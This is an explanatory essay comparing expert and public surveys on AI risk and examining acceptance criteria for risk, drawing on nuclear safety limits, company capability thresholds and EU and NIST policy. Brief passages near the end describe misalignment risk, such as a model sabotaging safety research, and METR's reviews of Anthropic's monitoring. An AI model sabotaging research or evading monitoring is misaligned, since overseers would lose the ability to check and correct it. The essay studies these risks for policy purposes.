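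Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that experts may pick risks outside their own field because those risks are prominent. Only 111 experts claimed expertise in overreliance, but everyone could pick it as a top concern, so the others may have been reacting to news stories about chatbots. If so, the 111 should have picked it less often than the rest. The paper doesn't report this comparison, though it would be simple to check.

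The other explanation is that the experts care about things the severity scale leaves out. This has more direct support. The survey's definition of overreliance mentions weaker social ties and emotional dependence, and none of the ten columns covers either. One expert chose overreliance because it develops silently and is very hard to reverse. The same expert had deliberately left out some highly probable risks because governments and companies would probably deal with them. The scale doesn't measure how reversible a harm is or whether anyone else will fix it. (The authors selected the published comments, so nobody can tell from them how common this reasoning was.)

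The two rankings can also differ even if every expert is consistent. Only about a quarter of the experts chose the top concern. If one expert in six puts a risk among the three most worrying and the rest consider it minor, it can rank high on one list and low on the other.

### Harm to AI systems

One of the 24 risks was that people might mistreat AI systems that can suffer. The scale had no column for this, so experts were asked to adapt the one for human and civil rights, which many found difficult.

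One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might quickly exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. Because the severity scale stops at 5, this view averages out to almost exactly 1. Another expert thought that current systems very probably have no welfare. This expert worried more about the harmful decisions people would make if they wrongly believed otherwise, and so was rating the opposite mistake from overlooking real suffering.

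The survey gave experts no way to separate the factual question of whether an AI system can suffer, which is unusually hard, from the value question of how much its suffering would matter. Saeri and colleagues sensibly left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned that its low ratings don't show it is unimportant. But they still report that "all 24 risks" kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

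### Which results depend on the scale

The researchers defend the scale by arguing that nobody can compare 24 very different risks without one. They adapted theirs from two existing scales, tested it on six experts and described its faults in detail. Asking about each type of harm separately would have been exhausting, because an expert who rated every risk would have had to fill in 480 sets of probabilities instead of 48.

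A simpler improvement would have been to ask experts to tick the column they had in mind. The team has published its data, but without this information nobody can calculate how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities concerns deaths, money or democracy.

The average severity scores also depend on the choice of numbers for the severity levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the team numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them, which treats the step from severe to catastrophic as the same size as the step from negligible to minor. Different numbers could change the top five. AI systems pursuing their own goals had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information, but false information made the top five and they didn't. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a severe harm would rank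 AI systems pursuing their own goals above false information.

The count of 18 is also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line. Even with the present thresholds, the risk from false information could fall on either side of that line, since its interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%.

The high rankings of weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and concentration of power look more secure. All three are in the top five both for severity and on the question about top concerns, which had no thresholds. Concentration of power might still rank lower for someone who cared only about deaths, since it seems more likely to damage democracy or the economy than to kill a million people.

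Better thresholds wouldn't fix the choice of experts. Some volunteered through a public form, and only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. The authors accept that their panel may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. (Forecasting tournaments gave only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for disasters that kill about 800 million people.)

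### From 10% to "intolerable"

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The public summary says "most". In MIT Sloan's press release, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation and calls the findings "a call to arms". Written out, the argument is:

1. Many AI risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.
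2. People should not tolerate a chance that high of a catastrophe.
3. Therefore governments and companies must do more to reduce these risks.

The experts' probabilities support only the first step. The second is a value judgment, and the survey didn't ask the experts how much risk is tolerable, though many of them co-wrote the paper and presumably don't object to it. Saeri and colleagues support that judgment with two American guidelines on dam safety, where the main concern is people drowning downstream.

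For deaths, the second step is easy to accept. A 10% chance of a million deaths means 100,000 expected deaths in five years, and hardly anyone would call that tolerable. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion, which is less than the damage Hurricane Katrina did, means an expected loss of $10 billion. Whether people should accept that chance from AI depends on what they get in return, and the survey didn't ask about benefits. According to the paper, the study ranked the risks by danger and did no cost-benefit analysis.

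They also say that 10% was only a "descriptive reference level" for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold. This is consistent with calling 10% intolerable, because the limit of what is tolerable could be much lower. MIT Sloan's release says the risks are "far above standard tolerability thresholds". But if the limit is, say, 0.1%, the six risks that fell short of 10% are intolerable too, and it hardly matters that the other 18 reached it. It matters much more whether the experts were thinking of a million deaths or a $100 billion loss.

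## Surveys that ask what worries people about AI

Some researchers think surveys shouldn't ask for probabilities of catastrophe at all. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers around the world who had recently posted papers in an online archive. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to speculative, long-term dangers.

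### What goes into a worry

A worry depends on who would suffer and what happens to be on a person's mind, as well as on how likely and severe the harm is. Women in the London survey were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%), perhaps because they think biased systems are more common, or because they or people they care about are more likely to be harmed by them.

The question also allowed only one top worry, so a danger that everybody ranked second would have scored zero. Here are four imaginary researchers:

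| Chance of extinction from AI | Top worry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Misinformation | It is happening now, and her own work could reduce it |
| 5% | Jobs | His sister is a translator |
| 1% | Extinction | Nothing else would be as bad |
| 0.5% | Extinction | He has just read a book about it |

The two people who name extinction give it a much lower probability than the two who don't. So the 3% doesn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. It is the share of researchers who named extinction, whereas the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey is a probability. All 4,260 researchers could have put the chance of extinction at 5% while 97% of them named something else.

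There is a reasonable objection to this. Suppose misinformation is certain to do some amount of harm. A 5% chance of extinction has a higher expected harm if extinction is more than 20 times as bad as that harm, and nearly everyone would say it is. So either most researchers think the chance is far below 5%, or they don't choose their worries by expected harm. The first is possible, since college graduates gave vastly lower estimates when they answered in the form "1 in X". The second is possible too, since the experts in the Delphi study ranked overreliance much higher as a concern than when ranking it by severity. The London survey can't settle this because it didn't ask for probabilities.

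The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Existential risk" was one of 51 categories, alongside "alignment and control" (4.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The AI Impacts question combined extinction and disempowerment. The four categories add up to about 10%, though the true share would be lower if some answers were in more than one category. Some of the worries about control were also probably about fairly ordinary failures.

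Beliefs affect some of these worries. About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. Of those, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

### The case against asking for probabilities

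O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking the AI Impacts question presents researchers as having special access to the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They have a point about the last, because their respondents wrote about lost skills, electricity use, low-quality content and the power of a few companies, all of which a question about extinction would have missed.

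The complaint about diversity is weaker. AI Impacts published the spread of its answers as well as the median, and the spread showed that researchers disagreed enormously. But answers to questions about worries don't show why people disagree. Two researchers may both write "jobs", one because she expects mass unemployment and the other because he expects only a few thousand layoffs but knows what losing a job does to a family.

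This matters because the team advises policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". People who live below a dam may worry most about their rent, but somebody should still inspect the dam. To decide what deserves attention, a government needs to know how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone can prevent it. The survey also closed in July 2024, and AI has advanced a long way since. Without the researchers' probabilities, it is hard to tell whether their worries should have changed.

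The two approaches would work well together. Organisers could start with the open question to find out which harms people have in mind, then describe those harms precisely and ask how likely each one is.

### Risks against benefits

The London team also asked about the balance of risks and benefits, and compared the answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits outweighed the risks or balanced them, compared with 57% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public.

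These figures leave out 15% of the public and 4% of the researchers, probably mostly people who were unsure. Among those who took a side, the shares are 91% for researchers and 67% for the public, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 24.

The rest of the gap has many possible causes. Researchers may expect more medical breakthroughs, care less about lost privacy, or be thinking of benefits that will go to people like themselves. There is some evidence that the two groups hold different beliefs about benefits, since 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of researchers said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. They agreed more about harms, and both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of ways AI could do damage, although they may still disagree about how likely those harms are. Beliefs about benefits therefore probably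 explain part of the gap in the overall balance, but its full cause is undetermined.

A question about priorities can be just as hard to interpret. For a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) got answers from 475 people, mostly academics. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of them put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. This may not be purely a value judgment in favour of caution, because 76% also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and some may have considered pursuing it a waste of time rather than a danger. The word "acceptable" also makes the first option hard to refuse, since few people want an unacceptable risk. The survey had no public sample, so it can't show a gap between experts and the public.

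### Expecting job losses and worrying about them

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people both what they believed and what worried them about the same subject. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts who had written or presented work for AI conferences. Pew surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024.

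| | Public | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% | 25 points |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI causing job loss | 56% | 25% | 31 points |

The gap in belief in the first row could explain part of the gap in concern in the second. If everyone who is highly concerned about job losses also expects them, then 64% of the experts who expect fewer jobs are highly concerned (25% out of 39%), compared with 88% of the public who do (56% out of 64%). If experts expected job losses as often as the public does but kept their 64% rate of concern, 41% of all experts would be highly concerned instead of 25%. The gap in belief would then account for 16 of the 31 points between experts and the public on concern. The same calculation gives 22 points if the public instead expected job losses as often as experts do and kept its 88% rate.

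So the belief that there will be fewer jobs might explain somewhat more than half of the gap in worry. The rest may come from different values or from other beliefs, such as how many jobs will be lost and how quickly. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), so they aren't always the less worried group.

On another question in Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 76% of experts but only 24% of the public said that AI was more likely to benefit than harm *them*. This gap needn't be a disagreement, because respondents were answering about different people. An AI researcher may be right that AI will help her career, and a call-centre worker may be right that it will end his, even if they agree about everything else. When asked about the United States, 56% of experts and 17% of the public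 expected AI to have a positive effect. Both groups were judging the same country, but "positive" mixes beliefs and values, so the answers don't show whether the gap comes from beliefs, values or both.

Matching answers don't show agreement either. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI, but the two groups may have had different reasons.

### Scientists expect more benefits

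The clearest gap in belief comes from work by Luye Bao. In spring 2022, Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,352 people at American institutions who had published research related to AI. The dissertation compares them with 2,700 US adults surveyed in early 2020 for an earlier study, Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*. Bao describes the answers as "risk and benefit perceptions", but respondents actually rated how likely ten outcomes were, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). These are the averages for six of them:

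| How likely is AI to do this? | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The scientists thought the benefits were more likely than the public did, but the two groups nearly agreed about the harms. This is mostly a difference in belief, although deciding what counts as "too much power" involves a value judgment. The two-year gap between the surveys may also have affected the results.

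Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists (41%) was "ambivalent" and thought both benefits and harms were likely. Another 23% were "supportive" and expected benefits more than harms, while 21% were "skeptical" and expected the reverse. The analysis found no supportive group among the public. A question about whether benefits outweigh risks would not identify the ambivalent group, because its members could reasonably give any answer.

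The groups are based on people's forecasts, although their names sound like attitudes. A "skeptical" scientist may want the same things from AI as a "supportive" one. The sizes of the groups also depend on the analysis. In the version published in 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues report that only 9.5% of scientists were skeptical and that 4.4% of the public now counted as positive.

These forecasts were somewhat related to the scientists' values. Politically liberal scientists rated the harms as more likely and the benefits as less likely than conservative ones did. But politics and attitudes to scientific authority together explained only about 5% of the variation in the scientists' answers about harms and 9% in their answers about benefits.

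### Four ratings for each future

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a German team (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked for beliefs and evaluations separately. They wrote 71 one-line descriptions of what AI might do within ten years and showed a random 15 to each of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom were also in Germany. People rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how beneficial it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The scales run from −100 to 100, so a negative likelihood means "rather unlikely".

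| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood (experts / public) | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 | 13 / −14 | 3 / −34 |
| creates many jobs | 16 / −31 | −21 / 29 | 60 / 2 | 44 / −5 |
| decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 | 55 / 6 | 39 / −15 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |
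| Average of all 71 | 25 / 13 | 19 / 35 | 15 / −5 | −4 / −20 |

The first two rows help explain Pew's result. The experts thought it even more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but they also expected it to create many, which the public doubted. If American experts think the same way, the gap Pew found largely reflects disagreement about whether new jobs will replace the old ones.

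The two groups also valued the loss of jobs differently, with experts close to neutral and the public seeing it as bad. This looks like a difference in values, since both groups considered job loss likely and about equally risky. But even this gap could partly reflect different beliefs, because some experts may expect new jobs to follow.

The last two scenarios show that people don't always answer separate questions independently. Both groups rated criminal misuse as riskier and worse overall than the destruction of humanity. People probably let likelihood affect their other ratings, or didn't take the idea of extinction seriously. The experts' ratings may also partly reflect chance, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario.

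### Half the weight, or a third

Brauner and colleagues also wanted to know how people balance risk against benefit. They didn't ask anyone directly. They averaged each person's ratings and used regression, which finds the formula that best predicts people's overall ratings from their ratings of risk and benefit:

Public: overall value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Experts: overall value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

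If two members of the public see the same benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, that person's predicted overall rating is 3.6 points lower. For experts, the difference is 2 points. The weight on risk is about half the weight on benefit for the public (0.36 ÷ 0.70) and about a third for experts (0.20 ÷ 0.62). The team concludes that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does.

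It is tempting to think this explains why experts like AI more, but it doesn't. The published averages make it possible to put each group's ratings into the other group's formula:

| Ratings of risk and benefit | Formula | Predicted overall value |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | −20 |
| Public | Experts | −20 |
| Experts | Public | 0 |
| Experts | Experts | −4 |

The public would be just as negative about AI as it is now if it combined its ratings of risk and benefit using the experts' formula, but it would be neutral if it gave the experts' ratings. The gap in overall value therefore comes from how risky and beneficial each group thinks AI is. Those ratings mix beliefs with values, so they don't show whether the groups differ in beliefs, values or both.

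The weights are also uncertain. The team's combined analysis tested whether one group's overall ratings were higher after accounting for risk and benefit, not whether the weights differed. The published margins of error suggest that the difference in the weight on risk is probably real. But with so few experts, their weight on risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3, and the difference in the weight on benefit could be due to chance.

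Even exact weights wouldn't show that anyone trades risk against benefit. The formula is based on differences between people, so it may not describe how any one person thinks. It also doesn't show which rating came first. Members of the public who rated AI's risks as high tended to rate its benefits as low. This may reflect the affect heuristic, in which people's overall feeling about AI shapes their risk ratings rather than the reverse.

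The scales are also a problem because, as with the nuclear waste sites, a weight means little unless we know what the ends of the scale stand for. The scales don't specify how many missed tumours make a risk of 100, or how many cured patients a benefit of 100. A health ministry that wanted to know how its citizens weigh the two would have to ask, for example, how many extra cancers an AI system must catch to make up for one patient it wrongly sends for surgery.

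## Who sets the acceptable level of risk, for reactors and for AI

A health ministry that knew exactly how its citizens weigh missed cancers against needless operations would still need a rule for deciding which AI systems hospitals may use. Safety regulators often rely on an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk above which an activity is not allowed or must be made safer. Choosing that level is a value question. Engineers address the factual question of how large the risk is, and the regulator compares their estimate with the criterion.

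In standard risk management, an organisation sets its risk criteria at the planning stage, before it analyses any risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). This order is sensible because people who have already seen a risk estimate can pick a criterion that it meets. Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain published numerical criteria for acceptable risk decades ago, but AI companies and governments have mostly avoided doing so.

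### One-tenth of one percent

In 1986 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, set two limits on the risk that a reactor adds to its neighbours' lives. The average neighbour's risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of dying from a cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer for any other reason. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the limits came to roughly

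0.1% × 5 in 10,000 = 1 in 2,000,000 a year for prompt deaths

0.1% × 2 in 1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer deaths

The five commissioners who run the NRC chose these numbers. According to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island prompted the work, and the goals were discussed in many forums before the NRC issued them. A draft stated the NRC's "preliminary views on the acceptable level of risks" and on how to trade safety against cost. Both the public and the industry could comment, and many industry commenters wanted 1% instead of 0.1%. The NRC published a trial version in 1983 and evaluated it before adopting the final one.

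Choosing 0.1% over 1% was a value judgment, and so was limiting each neighbour's risk instead of the total number of deaths. A plant that just met the cancer limit would be expected to cause 0.02 deaths a year if it had 10,000 neighbours and 0.6 if it had 300,000, and it would pass in both cases.

Engineers estimate the risk separately. They list the chains of failures that could damage the reactor, estimate how often each would happen, and work out how much radiation would reach people nearby. An engineer who discovers a new way for a pump to fail has to raise the estimate, but can't raise the limit to match.

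However, an owner can meet a risk limit by redoing the calculation instead of improving the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, pointed to two Tennessee plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, with the same design and the same owner. The owner first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, then recalculated and found it was twice as likely. The new figure may well be more accurate, but a precise limit is of little use if the estimate can change that much without any change to the plant.

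### Tolerable but not acceptable

Britain has two limits instead of one. In 1987 the inspector who had run the public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, publish its views on how much nuclear risk people should have to tolerate. It did so in 1988, invited comments and revised the document in 1992. It then extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The figures are all chances that a particular person will be killed in a given year:

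| Band | Risk to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 a year | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the two | Reduce the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Usually nothing more, beyond keeping the risk there |

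For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, on the reasoning that they have some choice about the risk and are paid to take it. Setting a different limit for workers on those grounds is purely a value judgment.

The regulator said that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". People tolerate a risk to get some benefit, and they expect somebody to keep trying to reduce it. Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a risk of death of 1 in 20,000 a year, and a new valve would halve it. Over 40 years the valve would save one life on average. If saving a life is valued at £2 million, the operator has to buy the valve at £3 million but not at £100 million. The cost becomes "grossly" disproportionate somewhere between those prices, and deciding where is another value judgment.

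The 1 in 10,000 figure was close to the average Briton's yearly risk of dying on the roads when the regulator first proposed it. The comparison makes the figure easier to picture but doesn't justify it, because drivers choose to drive and many people think the roads are too dangerous.

### Applying the reactor limits to AI

The British limits give a rough sense of how AI risks would rank if people judged them like other industrial risks. Each person's yearly risk is the yearly chance of the disaster multiplied by the share of people it would kill. In the survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The first row pessimistically treats the whole 5% as the chance of extinction and spreads it evenly over the century. The second row assumes a 10% chance over five years of an AI disaster that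 kills a million of the world's 8.2 billion people.

| Disaster | Chance per year | Each person's risk per year | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 | Unacceptable |
| Kills 1 million people | 2% | 1 in 410,000 | Tolerable |

The second result looks wrong, since hardly anyone would tolerate a 2% annual chance of a million deaths. It counts as tolerable because the criterion is applied to each person's risk separately, and each person is very unlikely to be among the million.

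The British regulator knew about this problem and suggested a separate limit for large accidents. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. The million-death disaster in the table is 100 times as likely as that limit allows and 20,000 times as deadly. So the same estimate can be tolerable under one official criterion and intolerable under another. Choosing between them requires deciding whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out, which is a value question.

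People could reasonably reject either limit for AI. Someone who expects AI to cure most cancers might accept more risk from it than from a power station. Someone who cares about future generations might accept much less risk of extinction than the 1 in 10,000 a year this scheme would allow.

### Limits written as capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies also promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Most of the thresholds they have published describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to hurt anyone.

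*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "critical" level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Microsoft's "high" level covers "meaningful uplift" to an attacker of low or medium skill. Magic, a coding start-up, had a more measurable threshold, and one of its triggers was a model that cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Meta started from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible.

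A good reason to use capabilities is that a company can test for them, while no test can show the yearly chance of a catastrophe. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability thresholds can contain an unstated level of accepted risk.

Suppose five groups a year attempt a certain attack on a power grid, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. A company decides to release any model that raises the chance to 3% or less. It has accepted up to

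5 × (3% − 1%) = 0.1

extra successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. Nobody at the company had to write that number down or even work it out. If twenty groups start trying, the same threshold allows one extra attack every two and a half years.

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way around this. Companies would first state how much risk is too much, for example as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of damage. They would then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds from day to day, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. This seems right. In the power-grid example, an outsider could then object to one extra attack every ten years without knowing how the company tests its models.

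### Riskier than what?

Many of these thresholds concern *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. Amazon's threshold, for example, covers what the model provides "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This avoids blaming a model for repeating what is already in a chemistry textbook. But the size of the added risk depends on the baseline. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing models with "appropriate" base cases, so somebody has to decide which cases are appropriate.

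Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year without AI, and each new model raises that chance by half a percentage point over its level with the models already on sale. After ten models, the chance is 6%. Each of the ten developers could truthfully report that it had added very little risk, yet the chance of an attack would be six times what it was without AI, and no one would have decided to accept that increase.

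What would happen without a particular model is a factual question. Whether to compare the model with last month's products or with a world without AI is a value question, because the choice determines who is responsible for the total risk. Either baseline can be unfair. Comparing each model with last month's products lets the total risk grow without limit, while comparing it with a world without AI blames the tenth developer for risk that nine others added.

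The choice of baseline can also leave an acceptance criterion with no effect. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, releasing yours adds almost no risk, and the rival can reason the same way about you. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions including that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The American reactor goals don't have this problem because they compare a plant's risk with the other risks its neighbours face, which don't rise when a second company builds a careless plant in another state.

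### Governments hand the question back

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU also said they would work on defining thresholds before the next summit in early 2025. According to Jackson and colleagues, there was no authoritative and generally accepted set by January 2026.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an official procedure. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models set their own acceptance criteria. They normally define risk tiers by capability, explain and justify how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a margin for error. They should go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable.

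This is better than nothing, because regulators can dispute a criterion that a company has to justify in writing. But the code doesn't contain a number, or even a comparison such as the NRC's 0.1% of other risks. Two developers could both follow the procedure even if one accepted a hundred times as much risk as the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) declined to set an acceptable level of risk for AI. It wrote that its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because what is tolerable depends heavily on the context. This is reasonable, since the framework covers everything from film recommendations to cancer screening, and Fischhoff and colleagues argued in 1980 that no all-purpose number for acceptable risk can exist.

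NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk" in pursuit of its objectives. This definition works badly for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because most of the people who would bear that risk are outside the organisation. It does work for a shop deciding whether its stock-ordering software is reliable enough, since the shop loses money if the software fails.

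### What "low" means

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes regular reports on how dangerous its models are. One danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, for instance by sabotaging safety research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in the trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

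A statement like this has three parts: an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, the evidence for that estimate, and the word "low". The testing organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's statements, and its verdict can differ from one part to another.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

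METR agreed that the risk was low but rejected much of the evidence for that estimate. This matters for planning because the risk may stay low when the next model arrives if safeguards are what keep it low, but will probably rise as models improve if they just can't do much damage yet.

METR reached similar conclusions about a different danger, that AI will automate research and development so quickly that people lose control of the results:

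| Anthropic's report | Danger | Anthropic's word | METR's view of the risk | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated research | Very low | Agreed | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | The report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
| August 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

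In the first case, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had leaned on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field. In the third case, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a lot of private data. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take more of that estimate on trust.

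None of these reviews settles whether the risk is acceptable. Whether a probability is "low" depends on what it is compared with. A 0.3% chance of rain is low, but a 0.3% yearly chance of everyone dying would be 30 times the British limit for a risk imposed on the public. METR and Anthropic could agree on 0.3%, agree that it is "low", and still disagree about whether anybody should take that risk.

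"Low" is also vague as an estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on claims that one thing is "unlikely", another "somewhat unlikely" and a third "likely to be mitigated". Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and each has a "low" chance even if the others have already happened. A reader who takes "low" to mean 10% would put the chance of all three at 1 in 1,000, while a reader who takes it to mean 1% would put it at 1 in 1,000,000. Anthropic could avoid much of this ambiguity by attaching a range of probabilities to each word, as the IPCC does, and by saying separately what level of risk would make it stop.

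### Should developers set the limits?

Developers know more than anyone else about their models. When Anthropic published its August report, its staff were making heavy use of "Model 2", a system it had no plans to release, so they could judge what that model could do better than any official. But even they were less sure than before, because their most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

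This is a strong argument for having developers help with the estimates, but a weak one for letting them choose the acceptance criterion. Reactor owners know their pumps better than the NRC's commissioners do, but they don't get to decide whether the limit is 0.1% or 1%. Developers' knowledge is more useful after somebody else has set the limit, for working out which capabilities would push the risk over it.

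The other argument is about speed. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to issue its final goals. Seven years before 2026, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page. If a regulator took that long to list dangerous capabilities, the list would describe obsolete software by the time it was finished.

But a limit on risk goes out of date much more slowly than a list of capabilities. Britain has used a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year since the 1980s, though the technology it applies to has changed enormously. The NRC's trial version also shows that a regulator can publish a provisional number and correct it later. So the need to move quickly is mostly a reason to let developers update their tests.

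The main argument against developers is that they profit from taking the risk and other people bear most of the harm. Suppose that releasing a model now, without another six months of safety work, would earn a company $2 billion. If things go wrong, the damage will be $500 billion, but the company is worth only $100 billion and can't lose more than that. Leave aside any benefit to customers. The release pays for the company if the chance of disaster is below

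$2 billion ÷ $100 billion = 2%

but for everyone taken together, it pays only if the chance is below

$2 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.4%

If the real chance is 1%, an honest company with perfect information will release the model, and society as a whole will be worse off. Better estimates won't help, because the two thresholds are based on different people's losses.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, makes a related point about outside scientists in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She notes that a loss of control over AI could harm them, but they gain much less than company employees do from faster AI development. She expects that industry standards would strike a very different balance between safety and speed if outside scientists helped write them. She wants companies and evaluators to publish far more of their evidence about risk first,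 because outsiders need it to debate the standards.

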